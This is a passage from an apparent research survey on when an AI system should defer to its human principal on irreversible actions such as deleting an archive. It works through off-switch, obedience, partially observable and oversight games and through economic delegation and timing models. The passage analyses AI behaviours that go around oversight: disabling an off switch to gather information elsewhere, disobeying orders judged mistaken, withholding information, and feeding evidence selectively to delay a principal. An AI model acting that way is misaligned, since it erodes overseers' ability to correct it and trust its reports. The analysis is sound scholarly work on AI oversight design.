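where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. With a mean of 1, the gain is about 0.40 when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it is about 0.004. In the first case the AI is 69 per cent sure that the action is good for her, and in the second it is 98 per cent sure. If asking cost her even 0.01 in time and attention, the second AI should act without asking.

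On average, an AI that knows more has less to gain from the human principal's answer. But new information can sometimes increase the gain. A warning sign, for example, can turn a clear case into a close one, which gives the AI more reason to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also let the human make mistakes, more often when little is at stake. She lets the action proceed with probability

π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

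where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 1, she wrongly blocks an action worth 1 to her 27 per cent of the time, but an action worth 3 only 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the gain from deferring when the mean of *U* is 1.

| AI's uncertainty (σ) | She never errs | She errs, with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |

The uncertain AI should still defer to a person who makes mistakes, but the other two should not. For normally distributed *U*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the gain is

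σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |E[*U*]| × Pr(she overrides the AI's best guess).

Here π′ measures how much more likely she is to approve an action when it becomes slightly more valuable. The second term is the value that would be lost through her overrides if they were unrelated to *U*. Deferring is worthwhile only if the first term outweighs the second, and the first term shrinks with the square of the AI's uncertainty. It is too small in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't recognise a fault in its driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

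The human in this game is also the AI's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable its off switch, gather information elsewhere and then decide for itself. This is the off-switch version of the objection that an AI can wait for news without consulting anyone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for deference: calibrated uncertainty, an informative human and no other source of information about *U*.

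### The archive: when should the AI delete without waiting?

Let *c* be the AI's confidence that nobody needs the archive. Deleting today is worth 10*c* − 30(1 − *c*), or 40*c* − 30. Waiting for the news is worth 9*c*, because the company then deletes only if nobody needs the files. Deleting today is better if

40*c* − 30 > 9*c*, which means *c* > 30/31.

This threshold, about 96.8 per cent confidence that nobody needs the files, is equivalent to a 1 in 31 chance that somebody does. At 99 per cent, deleting today is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 8.91, so a rule that made the AI wait for the manager would cost the company 0.69. The threshold is below 100 per cent only because of the storage fee. If the news came at once and cost nothing, the AI should ask however confident it was.

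An unreliable manager lowers the threshold. Suppose only she receives the news and, whatever it is, she decides wrongly with probability *e*. At 90 per cent confidence, waiting for her is worth 8.1 − 11.2*e*, which is better than deleting today if she errs less than about 19 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, waiting is better only if she errs less than about 5 per cent of the time.

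The AI's confidence must also be justified. If it is 98 per cent confident that each archive in a group is unneeded, but only 93 per cent are, it will delete them all at once for an average of 7.2 each, when waiting would have brought 8.37. Calibration this good is hard to demonstrate. To show at the usual 95 per cent level of statistical confidence that people need fewer than 1 in 31 archives of a given kind, the company would have to check 92 of them without finding one that anybody needed. An AI may not have such a record even after managing the storage for a year.

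An overconfident AI is hard to correct, but making it so unsure of itself that it always asks reduces the value it produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a variant of the game where the AI receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The AI produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true quality of the signal. With more uncertainty than that, it had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

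### Knowing the facts and knowing what she wants

The payoff *U* depends on both the facts and the principal's wishes, and the AI may be unsure about either. An AI that has read every access log may be very well informed about whether anyone will need the archive, but the logs don't show how much the company would mind losing it.

If deleting a needed archive causes a loss of *L*, the confidence threshold for deletion is *L*/(*L* + 1), which is 30/31, or 96.8 per cent, when *L* is 30. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the files have some special importance to the company, which would make the loss 1,000 instead of 30. The expected loss is then 127, and the threshold rises to 127/128, or 99.2 per cent. An AI that is 98 per cent sure of the facts would delete the archive if it took *L* to be 30, but should wait if it accounts for the possible larger loss.

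The AI should also ask the company how bad the loss would be, because the company can answer today. If the answer is 30, the AI deletes the files at once, with an expected payoff of 9.2. If the answer is 1,000, it waits, with an expected payoff of 8.82. Asking raises the expected payoff from 8.82 to 9.16. So an AI with excellent data about the world can still have good reason to consult its principal, and for this kind of question it doesn't need to wait for news.

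The human may also know something the AI doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an AI that knew her utility function exactly might lack such a fact and so choose something she knows to be disastrous.

### The cost of obedience

In the Off-Switch Game, the human can only permit or stop a plan. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human instead orders an action in each round, and the AI decides whether to carry it out or do something else. She knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order. The AI doesn't know what she values and learns about it from her orders.

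Milli and colleagues define the AI's *autonomy advantage* as the expected reward from what it does minus the expected reward from following the human's order. This is close to the negative of the value of keeping authority, except that here the human gives an order first and the AI then decides whether to follow it. An AI that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that the best possible AI never has a negative advantage, and that it always obeys only if the human never gives a wrong order. Requiring obedience from an AI with a correct model of the human therefore lowers the expected reward whenever she makes mistakes.

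Suppose the manager knows today whether anyone needs the archive, but one in five of her orders is wrong. If the AI is 90 per cent confident that nobody needs it, obeying her is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 30 = 6.6 and deleting regardless is worth 6, so the AI should obey. If it is 97 per cent confident, obeying is worth 7.58 and deleting regardless is worth 8.8, so obeying leaves the company 1.22 worse off on average. At that confidence, the AI can take an order to keep the files into account and still correctly conclude that the order was probably a mistake.

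This result assumes that the AI has the right model of what she cares about, and Milli and colleagues doubt that real systems will. If the model leaves out something she values, the AI obeys less than it should and may do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant considerations, the AI obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys.

To see why omissions are worse, suppose an AI's model includes only storage costs and the chance that somebody will need the files. The manager orders the AI to keep an expensive archive that nobody will ever open. Her reason may be a promise to the family of the company's founder, which the model leaves out. Nothing in the model could justify the order, so the AI treats it as a mistake and deletes the archive.

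Milli and colleagues suggest a test for gaps in the AI's model. With some methods of estimating the principal's values, the AI follows her first order whenever any values in its model could justify it. If an AI using such a method is about to disobey her first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. For now, Milli and colleagues advise building systems that err on the side of obedience.

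Their simulations and most of their proofs also assume that rounds are independent, so no action closes off a later one. The results therefore describe the average over many orders and don't cover a single irreversible mistake. The AI's advantage also takes time to appear. It is eventually largest with the least reliable humans, but the AI learns more slowly from them because their orders are the noisiest evidence of what they value.

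### When the AI has private information

The human in the Off-Switch Game knows everything relevant about the action, unlike in the hard case, where the AI has read the logs and she has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets each side see only part of the situation. The two still want the same thing, and the human is perfectly rational.

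One of their examples is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI has obtained some code to delete the files and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
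|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for her, she cannot tell whether its code is legacy or modern. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2, so the expected payoff is 1. The two do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code fails harmlessly on the wrong system, so running it unasked is worth 1 on average. When the AI waits, she can infer that the code is modern and agree only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then 7/4, the best they can achieve without talking to each other.

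The AI here bypasses a perfectly rational human whose aims it shares, because always deferring would waste what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. Letting one side make every decision can lead to worse outcomes when each knows something the other doesn't, as in the hard case for the archive.

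Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always defers when the human can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, they do better by dividing the work differently. The AI runs one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Letting the AI send her a message can have the same effect if the message is short. Suppose the AI knows which of three archives somebody has proposed for deletion, and the principal knows which of three situations the company is in. All nine combinations are equally likely, and deletion has these payoffs:

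| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive X | 4 | −2 | −10 |
| Archive Y | −2 | 4 | −10 |
| Archive Z | 3 | 3 | −1 |

If the AI can't say which archive it is, it should always wait. She then allows deletion in situations 1 and 2, for an average of 10/9. If the AI can choose between two messages, the best plan is to use one for X and the other for Y, and to delete Z without asking, because asking about Z would make one of the messages ambiguous. This raises the average to 13/9. With a third message for Z, the AI can go back to waiting every time, and the average is 14/9. More communication therefore doesn't always lead to more deference. Garber and colleagues prove that one extra message can take an AI from always waiting to almost never waiting.

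An AI built on a language model can usually write "this is legacy code" instead of conveying it through when it chooses to ask. If it can pass on everything relevant, she loses nothing in this model when it always defers. In the file example, she would then get 2, more than under any arrangement without communication. In practice, the AI can pass on only what she has time to read and is able to understand. Garber and colleagues also assume that her attention is free, although earlier work they cite, by Freedman and Gleave, found that the main results of the original game depend on this assumption. Garber and colleagues leave open how often cases like theirs arise in practice.

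Garber and colleagues also consider a human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask her. Giving her better information can lower the payoff for both of them. An AI that pursued only the payoff could then have a reason to withhold information from her, which would defeat the purpose of having it as an adviser.

A designer can also make deference part of the AI's goals, so that it doesn't depend on what the AI is unsure about. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach in an adapted version of the partially observable game. It defines a small set of utilities for the AI and shows that they guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the AI lets people correct it or shut it down. One of its definitions covers whether the off switch works, so that the AI does shut down if it waits and is then told to stop. Deference of this kind would persist as the AI learned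 more. It gives up the payoff that the AI could have added by acting alone, which in the file example is 3/4 if the human and the AI cannot talk and zero if they can.

### Oversight that costs something

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the model to a long series of decisions in which oversight is costly. At each step the AI either carries out its proposed action ("play") or defers to the human ("ask"). At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. She can replace or stop the action only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee.

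Their main theorem states that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking at some point, the human does not lose. It assumes that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, which means that when either party alone changes its behaviour, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as a single shared function, the potential. It also assumes that the part of the human's payoff not captured by the potential doesn't fall when the AI asks less. If the AI gains by playing, the potential has therefore risen. The human's payoff changes by that rise plus the change in the remaining part, which is at least zero, so she does not lose.

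The result follows largely from its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give the AI and the human the same reward, in which case whatever benefits one obviously benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result. If the two payoffs differ by at most δ and the AI gains more than 2δ by playing, the human gains too.

That result gives no assurance about the biased AI that counts the loss of a needed archive as 8 instead of 30. The AI values immediate deletion at 8.2, but deletion is worth only 6 to the company, so δ is at least 2.2. The AI's preference for deleting at once is only 0.1, far below 4.4.

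Overman and Bayati trained pairs of learning systems to play the game, one as the AI and one as the overseer. In a simulated grid with lava that the original AI had never learned to avoid, the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both sides ended up intervening in about 28 per cent of steps. The overseer knew only which moves were immediately safe and picked one of them at random. This suggests a less capable overseer can still be useful if she can recognise danger.

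A second test used 144 tasks in which an assistant works with tools such as email, smart locks and payment services, often on incomplete instructions. One copy of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and another played the overseer, so the test does not show how people would behave. After training, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones, and the overseer's rates were similar. Overman and Bayati had also marked each step as risky or safe when they built the tasks, and the systems learned by incurring simulated penalties. A company could train an AI this way in a simulator, but it couldn't let the AI learn by making real irreversible deletions.

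### When nobody listens to the request

The players in the Oversight Game have no private information. Tong (2026) gives both players some in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound. The operator on the floor can't see this, but she knows how much she values safety relative to speed, and the robot doesn't.

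For an operator who cares about safety, the retrieval is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. She thinks the chance of damage is 30 per cent, so the retrieval's expected value to her is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The robot thinks the operator is equally likely to be this kind or one who would want the retrieval in any case. Asking reduces the payoff by 100.

Suppose the bracket is damaged and the robot asks. If the operator draws no conclusion from being asked, she still expects a gain of 49 and lets it go ahead. The robot can foresee this, so it goes ahead without asking, to save the cost, and topples the shelf. She would choose to oversee only if she thought the chance of damage was above 430/1,270, or about 34 per cent.

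If she and the robot both understand that it asks only when the bracket is damaged, she will stop the retrieval when it asks. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the robot thinks the chance that she cares about safety is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent. This threshold does not depend on how likely she thought damage was beforehand. On average, the shared understanding is worth 96 per retrieval compared with never asking. It would be worth nothing if the robot also asked before safe retrievals, because she would then learn nothing from a request. A rule that an AI must ask before every action can therefore make it harder for a person to notice the request that matters.

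Tong also considers repeated rounds. An operator who ignores requests can learn from the results, since a damaged bracket leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item nine times out of ten and a sound one never does. She can also learn if the robot keeps asking whenever there is damage, because she takes its requests seriously after ignoring the first one and seeing the harm occur. Both ways of learning involve at least one accident in this example, which Tong's model allows because each round starts over. A permanent deletion may leave no second round, so the principal needs to know what a request means before she receives the first one.

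## Advice or delegation when the AI would act too early or too late

In most of the off-switch models, the AI shares the principal's aims. But an AI that knows more than the principal may also prefer a different date for an irreversible action, as human managers often do. In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) describe a product manager who wants an early launch because he is building an empire, and a plant manager who wants a late closure because he would have to move. Head office knows less than either manager, and can either hear their advice and make the decision itself or delegate the decision to them.

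In their model, a principal can take an irreversible action at any time, and an agent who knows how good the action is sends her cheap-talk messages. Acting at time *t* is worth θ*X*(*t*) − *I* to the principal and θ*X*(*t*) − *I* + *b* to the agent. If the action is drilling an oil well, *X* is the oil price, which both can see, *I* is the cost of drilling, and θ is the amount of oil, which only the agent knows. Each wants to act when *X* reaches a trigger of the kind McDonald and Siegel derived. A positive *b* lowers the agent's trigger, biasing it towards haste, and a negative *b* biases it towards delay. Both sides know *b*. The principal cannot pay the agent or commit in advance to following its advice.

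### When the company must fix the date today

An appendix to the paper replaces the moving price with a single best date, and its numbers also fit the archive example. Suppose the company will certainly delete its archive at some point, and the best date, θ, is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and two years from now. The AI system knows θ because it has read the company's contracts. Deleting at date *t* gives the company a loss of (*t* − θ)², so it loses by deleting either early or late. A hasty AI would like to delete an eighth of a year (about six and a half weeks) before θ, and an AI biased towards delay would like to delete an eighth of a year after it. The average squared errors below are calculated from this example.

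With no advice, the company would delete at 1.5 years, for an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.0833. If the AI decided, it would always miss by an eighth of a year, for a squared error of 0.0156.

Now suppose the company keeps the decision but must fix the date today, after a single report from the AI. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of one-off decisions like this, a biased expert cannot credibly report everything it knows. If the company believed exact dates, a hasty AI would name a date six and a half weeks too early. The company would learn to add six and a half weeks, the AI would subtract more, and exact dates would no longer be informative.

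The company can still believe a vaguer report. A hasty AI can truthfully report whether the best date is before or after 1.75, and the company then deletes at the middle of the reported range, either 1.375 or 1.875. If the best date is exactly 1.75, the AI would like to delete at 1.625, which is halfway between those two deletion dates, so it gains nothing by misreporting. For an AI biased towards delay, the dividing date is 1.25. (The published example swaps these two dividing dates by mistake, but the average error is the same.) With either bias, the average squared error is 0.0365.

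Delegation is better, at 0.0156, whether the AI would act too early or too late. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, similarly concluded that for one-off decisions in general, a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent instead of asking for its advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the archive example, delegation is better until the bias reaches about 0.29 years. Beyond that, the company should ignore the AI and delete at 1.5.

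Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This counts against the common form of human oversight in which a person can only approve or reject what an AI system proposes. However, the finding is about one-time decisions, so it may not apply to a principal who can wait.

### An AI that would rather wait

Suppose the company can listen to the AI as time passes and delete the archive whenever it likes. An AI biased towards delay says "wait" until six and a half weeks after the best date, and then says "delete". The company can then work out when the best date was, but it can't go back, and waiting any longer would only make things worse, so it deletes at once. The AI can foresee this and has no reason to misreport, because honest advice gets it exactly the date it wants.

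If the company has heard nothing by 1.875, it knows that the best date is between 1.75 and 2. The middle of that range is 1.875, so the company deletes then, without waiting for the AI's recommendation. Three quarters of the time, the company follows the AI and the squared error is 0.0156. In the remaining quarter, the squared error averages 0.0052. The overall average is 0.0130, a sixth less than if the AI decided.

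Grenadier and colleagues prove that the principal could do no better than this even if she could commit in advance to any rule for using the agent's reports. She doesn't need to commit, because when a recommendation comes too late she can't go back and act earlier. Keeping authority is never worse than delegating to an agent of this kind, however large its bias, and the advantage comes from being able to stop waiting. In the example they plot, drilling costs 1, the best well is worth 1 times the oil price, the worst is worth 0.15 times the price, and the agent's bias towards delay is 0.25. The principal follows the agent's advice until the price reaches about 9.6 and then drills anyway. If the bias were more than about 74 per cent of the drilling cost, she would ignore the agent from the start.

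An AI system that its developers have trained to avoid irreversible steps may be biased towards delay, so its principal will often act later than she should. But when it does recommend an irreversible step, such as deletion, she can believe it, because the recommendation goes against its bias.

Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, finds a related pattern in deciding when to stop an experiment. The agent values successes more than the principal does, so it wants to continue longer. It also has private information about how promising the experiment is. The best rule lets agents who start out pessimistic choose when to stop, and restricts the optimistic ones. As a result, the pessimists experiment too much and the most optimistic agents too little. According to Grenadier and colleagues, the principal has no reason to abandon this rule partway through, but she would have one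 if the agent wanted to experiment less than she did.

### An AI in a hurry

A hasty AI would like to recommend deletion six and a half weeks before the best date. If it did, the company would infer the best date from the recommendation and wait until then. The AI would then have a reason to make its recommendation even earlier, so the recommendation would no longer reveal the best date. Although the company can't go back in time, it can always wait longer, so it can't commit itself to following a hasty adviser.

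The only useful advice the AI can still give is as vague as in the one-off decision. At 1.375 it says "delete" if the best date is before 1.75, and otherwise it says "wait" until 1.875. Advice throughout the two years is no better for the company than a single report today, and the error remains 0.0365.

| Arrangement | AI biased towards delay | AI biased towards haste |
|---|---|---|
| Company decides without advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
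| Company fixes the date today after one report | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Company decides, with advice as time passes | 0.0130 | 0.0365 |
| AI decides | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |

Compared with delegating, keeping authority reduces the error by 0.0026 if the AI is biased towards delay and increases it by 0.0208 if the AI is hasty. Most people who want humans to control irreversible actions are worried about a hasty AI, but the principal learns least from that AI's recommendations. Keeping authority lets her avoid deleting too early, as the AI would, but she loses much of its information.

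This appears to contradict the earlier archive result, in which keeping authority was worth 2.1 to the company because the AI counted the loss of a needed archive as 8 instead of 30 and would have deleted it at once. But the company was going to learn within a month whether anyone needed the files, so it could do without the AI's advice. In the timing model, the principal learns θ only through the agent. Whether she should keep authority over a hasty AI depends largely on whether she will get the information without its help.

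It also depends on the size of the bias. Grenadier and colleagues, in their *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations*, prove that delegating to a hasty agent is better than taking its advice if its bias is small enough, and worse if the bias is large enough. They don't give a general dividing line, but their formulas produce a simple one for a standard case. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and an informed principal would act when the project was worth twice its cost. With *b* as a share of the cost, her expected payoff is then proportional to

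(1 − 2*b*) / (12(1 − *b*)²) if the agent decides, and

1 / (4(3 + *b*)) if she decides after hearing its advice.

Delegation is better when *b* is less than one fifth of the cost. When *b* is half the cost, delegation is worth nothing to the principal, because the agent acts as soon as the project breaks even.

### Delegating after a waiting period

The principal can also keep authority for a fixed period, during which nobody takes the action, and then hand it over. In the archive example, the best time to hand it over is 1.125. If the best date for deletion is before 1.25, a hasty AI deletes the archive as soon as it has authority, and the average squared error is 0.0052. If the best date is later, the AI deletes an eighth of a year early, as it would under immediate delegation. The overall average squared error is 0.0130, lower than with advice (0.0365) or immediate delegation (0.0156).

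The waiting period helps because it rules out only the deletions most likely to be premature. After it ends, the company benefits fully from the AI's knowledge. Grenadier and colleagues show that a principal with a hasty agent can never do better than to delegate at the right time, even by committing to rules in advance. The greater the agent's bias, the later she should delegate. With a bias of a quarter of a year, the company should wait until 1.25 to delegate. The error is then 0.0417, compared with 0.0625 for immediate delegation and 0.0833 for advice, which is worthless at that bias.

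With a minimum retention period, the company bars the AI system from deleting the files before a set date and lets it choose after that. No human reviews the individual deletion. In this example, the rule controls a hasty AI better than a person who hears its recommendations and decides herself.

If the AI is biased towards delay, delegating at the start and taking authority back at 1.875 leads to the same dates as keeping authority and following the AI's advice.

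### When the principal may find out for herself

Grenadier and colleagues extend their model to let the principal learn θ independently, from news that arrives at a random time. The agent is biased towards delay. The news helps her directly, because she may be able to act at a better time than the agent would have recommended, and the prospect of it also improves the agent's advice. An agent that waits for its preferred oil price now risks the price falling and the news then arriving, in which case she will drill at once at a price the agent considers too low. The agent therefore recommends drilling sooner.

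The size of this effect depends on how soon she expects the news. In the case they plot, an informed principal would drill the best well at a price of 1.92, while the agent would prefer to wait for 2.40. By their equations, if news arrives at an average rate of once a year, the agent would recommend drilling at 2.28, which closes about a quarter of the gap. At a rate of once in ten years, the recommended price falls only to 2.37. Information can thus be valuable before the principal receives it, just because the agent expects her to receive it. But this requires a price that can fall. In the archive example only time passes, so she would get only the direct benefit.

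The extension doesn't cover hasty agents, but the archive example can be used for them. Let *q* be the probability that the company will learn the best date for itself before the end of the first year. If it keeps authority over a hasty AI, its average error is (1 − *q*) × 0.0365, which is lower than the 0.0156 from delegating today if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. The company can do better than either by keeping authority until 1.125 and delegating only if it still doesn't know the date. Its average error is then (1 − *q*) × 0.0130.

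In this model, the principal can't take authority back from a hasty agent. Delegation is therefore irreversible too, and the prospect of learning is a reason to delay it.

### Evidence instead of recommendations

Cheap talk is the weakest form of advice because the listener can't check it. An AI system can often supply stronger evidence, such as the contracts that mention the archive or the results of a search that the company can repeat. Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study this kind of advice in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*. In their model, neither the agent nor the principal knows at first how good the action is. The agent chooses which tests to run and when, but it can't fake or hide the results.

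When evidence is verifiable, a hasty agent discloses all of it at once, including the bad news. The principal knows that the agent will want to publish any evidence that might speed up her decision, so she waits for it. Holding evidence back would therefore only prolong the delay. Full disclosure lets her act at exactly the right time. The agent may end up worse off than if it had been unable to disclose anything, because without evidence she might have acted sooner.

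This depends on the principal being willing to wait, and in the model it never has to wait more than an instant for the next test result. If each search of the records took a month and storage was expensive, an AI might count on the company giving up before the search was finished. The AI must also be unable to run ten searches and show only the three that favour deletion. If the company can meet these conditions, asking a hasty AI for checkable evidence is much better than asking it when to delete.

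An agent biased towards delay is the harder case when the evidence is verifiable. If its interests are close enough to the principal's, it stays quiet until its own preferred time and then reveals everything, much as it would with cheap talk. If the conflict is large, it "pipets" information, releasing just enough at each point to stop the principal from acting.

The archive example shows how little a principal may gain from a search designed by a biased AI. Suppose no outside news is coming, and a company that believes there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will need the files is about to delete them for an expected payoff of 6. The AI's operator penalises it for any lost file, so it is biased towards keeping them. It designs a search that flags every archive somebody needs and a third of those nobody needs. The search has a 0.4 probability of flagging this archive. If it does, the chance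 of a need rises to 25 per cent, which makes the company indifferent between deleting the files and keeping them. Suppose it then keeps them, for a payoff of 0. If the search does not flag the archive, the company deletes it and saves 10. The company's average payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as with no search, but the files now have a 40 per cent chance of surviving instead of none. A search that flagged every needed archive and no others would have given the company an average payoff of 9.

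Orlov and colleagues apply the model to drug companies that want to delay a recall. A company may commission noisy trials that are unlikely to reveal much harm. If bad news keeps accumulating, it eventually runs a conclusive trial and withdraws the drug voluntarily. Orlov and colleagues suggest treating a long series of inconclusive tests as a sign of possible trouble, and a principal could apply the same rule to an AI system that keeps finding reasons for one more check. They also argue informally that these patterns can persist even when the agent knows the truth from the start.

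### Setting a standard for approval

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an informer who pays for research and an evaluator who decides whether to approve an irreversible action, such as putting a drug on the market. The informer benefits from approval whether or not the drug is good. It can't hide its results, but it can stop the research. The paper compares three arrangements, which roughly follow the history of American drug regulation.

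Under *informer authority*, the informer makes a single request that the evaluator must accept or reject. The informer stops researching as soon as the evaluator is just willing to approve. Suppose an AI system wants to delete an archive that somebody needs with probability 0.4. The company gains 10 from the deletion if nobody needs the archive and loses 30 if somebody does. The AI searches the records until the probability falls to 0.25 and then asks. Deletion is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0 to the company, so it gains nothing from the AI's research, even though it approves the request freely.

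In the second arrangement, the evaluator can ask for more evidence. She demands more than the minimum because she doesn't pay for the research. But a higher standard also leads the informer to abandon doubtful cases sooner.

In the third arrangement, she announces a standard before the research begins and keeps to it. The standard is more lenient than the one she would insist on in the second, because a lenient standard persuades the informer to continue for longer. Both sides are better off than without the commitment. A company can do the same by specifying in advance what an AI system must show before it may delete an archive, instead of repeatedly asking for one more search.

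Henry and Ottaviani also find that informer authority is often best for society if research is expensive or delay is harmful. The informer then abandons fewer good projects, and the good ones win approval sooner. This is a serious argument against strict human approval, but it depends on counting the informer's payoff as well as the evaluator's. A drug company's profits benefit somebody, but the principal should leave out an AI system's score for freeing storage space because the score itself benefits nobody. If she counts only her own payoff, announcing a standard never leaves her worse off, because she could always announce the one the informer would have aimed for anyway.

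### What the timing models assume

The principal in the timing model knows the direction and size of the AI's bias, but a company that has just bought an AI system may know neither. In the archive example, knowing the size is enough. If the company delegates but allows deletion only between 1.125 and 1.875, and deletes the files itself if the AI has not done so by the end of that period, the average error is 0.0130 whether the AI is hasty or slow. The direction doesn't matter because the early limit restrains only a hasty AI and the late limit only a slow one. A company that is also unsure of the size can't set these limits precisely.

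The models also rule out payments that depend on what the agent does. Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information*, let an owner write contracts that reward managers for effort and honest reporting. Investment still differs from what it would be without the conflict, and tends to happen later. Grenadier and colleagues find that simple payments for acting or for waiting never remove the conflict completely. A developer does something similar when changing what an AI system's training rewards. If that removed the bias, the bias would no longer be a reason to choose advice over delegation, or the reverse.

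A further assumption is that the agent knows θ from the start and learns nothing more about it. Quasi-option value depends on information that has not yet arrived, and an AI system may be the first to receive it. Escobar and Zhang (2021), in *Delegating learning*, study a biased agent that begins as uninformed as the principal and then learns privately. The principal has to get the agent both to spend enough time learning and to report what it finds. An AI that wants to delete an archive might stop reading the logs too soon.

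All these results also assume that the agent adjusts its advice to the way the principal uses it. An AI system might not. If a hasty AI always recommended deletion exactly six and a half weeks early, the company could add six and a half weeks and delete on the best date every time. Whether a given system adjusts its advice depends partly on its training. If its developers reward it when users act promptly on its recommendations, it may learn to make them even earlier as users learn to wait.

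## How good the later human choice is

The argument for leaving an irreversible choice to the principal depends on her using the later information well. If she makes enough mistakes, like the error-prone human in the Off-Switch Game, her decision can be worse than no decision.

In the archive example, leaving the choice to a manager who hears the news after a month but decides wrongly with probability *e* is worth

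0.9 × 9 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 31 × *e* = 8.1 − 11.2*e*.

This beats the 6 from deleting today only if *e* is below about 19 per cent.

| What the manager does after a month | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Never errs | 8.1 |
| Errs 10 per cent of the time | 6.98 |
| Errs 30 per cent of the time | 4.74 |
| Approves every deletion | 5 |
| Refuses every deletion | 0 |

If the manager approves everything, the company ends up 1 worse off than if an autonomous AI had deleted the files today, because it pays for a month's storage and then ignores what it has learned.

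Her wrong refusals matter more than her wrong approvals because most archives are unneeded. Let *a* be the probability that she approves deleting files somebody needs, and *r* the probability that she refuses to delete files nobody needs. Her choice is worth 8.1 − 3.1*a* − 8.1*r*. If she never refuses wrongly, waiting remains worthwhile until she approves two thirds of the harmful deletions. If she never approves wrongly, it remains worthwhile only until she refuses about a quarter of the harmless ones.

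The manager can err more often when a wrong deletion does more harm. If a wrong deletion meant a loss of 60 today and 61 in a month, deleting today would be worth only 3, and the manager could err up to 36 per cent of the time before waiting became the worse choice.

All these thresholds assume that the AI would otherwise delete immediately. An AI that waited, received the same news and never erred would get 8.1, so any mistake by the manager would make her the worse choice. If both can wait and learn, the company should compare their error rates.

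### Experiments on waiting

A principal with authority may also act too soon. If the manager deletes the archive today, the company gets 6, the same as if a hasty AI had deleted it. Her impatience would remove the benefit of human control, though it wouldn't make that control harmful.

*Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009) tested whether people can learn to time an irreversible investment. In the experiment, 69 undergraduates each watched a project's value move up and down on a screen about five times a second. A student could invest once per round and earn the value minus the cost. The opportunity could vanish at any moment, and a student who had not yet invested then earned nothing. This is McDonald and Siegel's problem, with the risk of losing the opportunity in place of a discount rate.

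Each student played 80 paid rounds under one of four conditions. The best plan was to invest once the value exceeded the cost by a premium that was fixed for each condition. *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), the working-paper version, gives the average premium at which students invested.

| Best premium over cost | Average in rounds 1–20 | Average in rounds 61–80 |
|---|---|---|
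| 18% | 16% | 20% |
| 49% | 26% | 37% |
| 50% | 31% | 40% |
| 80% | 48% | 80% |

The averages correct for the 56 per cent of rounds that ended before the student invested. Without the correction, the students would look more impatient than they were, because the opportunity was more likely to disappear before a patient student acted.

Where waiting was worth a lot, students at first invested much too early. With practice, the average shortfall fell by almost half in the two middle conditions and disappeared in the one with the highest premium. In that condition, though, individual students' premiums varied about four times as much at the end as at the start, so the accurate average combines very different strategies.

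Students held out for more in the next round if they had invested before the value peaked, and settled for less if the opportunity had vanished. They seem to have reacted more strongly to a vanished opportunity than to having invested too early. In simulations, this imbalance led to better decisions than equal reactions did in every condition except the one with the lowest premium.

A principal who decides about permanent deletions rarely gets such practice. The students could watch the value keep changing after they invested, so they saw what they would have gained by waiting. A company that deletes an archive may never find out that somebody would have needed it. Its manager is therefore more like a student in the first 20 rounds, when the usual mistake was investing too early. She could practise without losing any files by working through past cases whose outcomes the company already knows.

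### How people supervise AI agents

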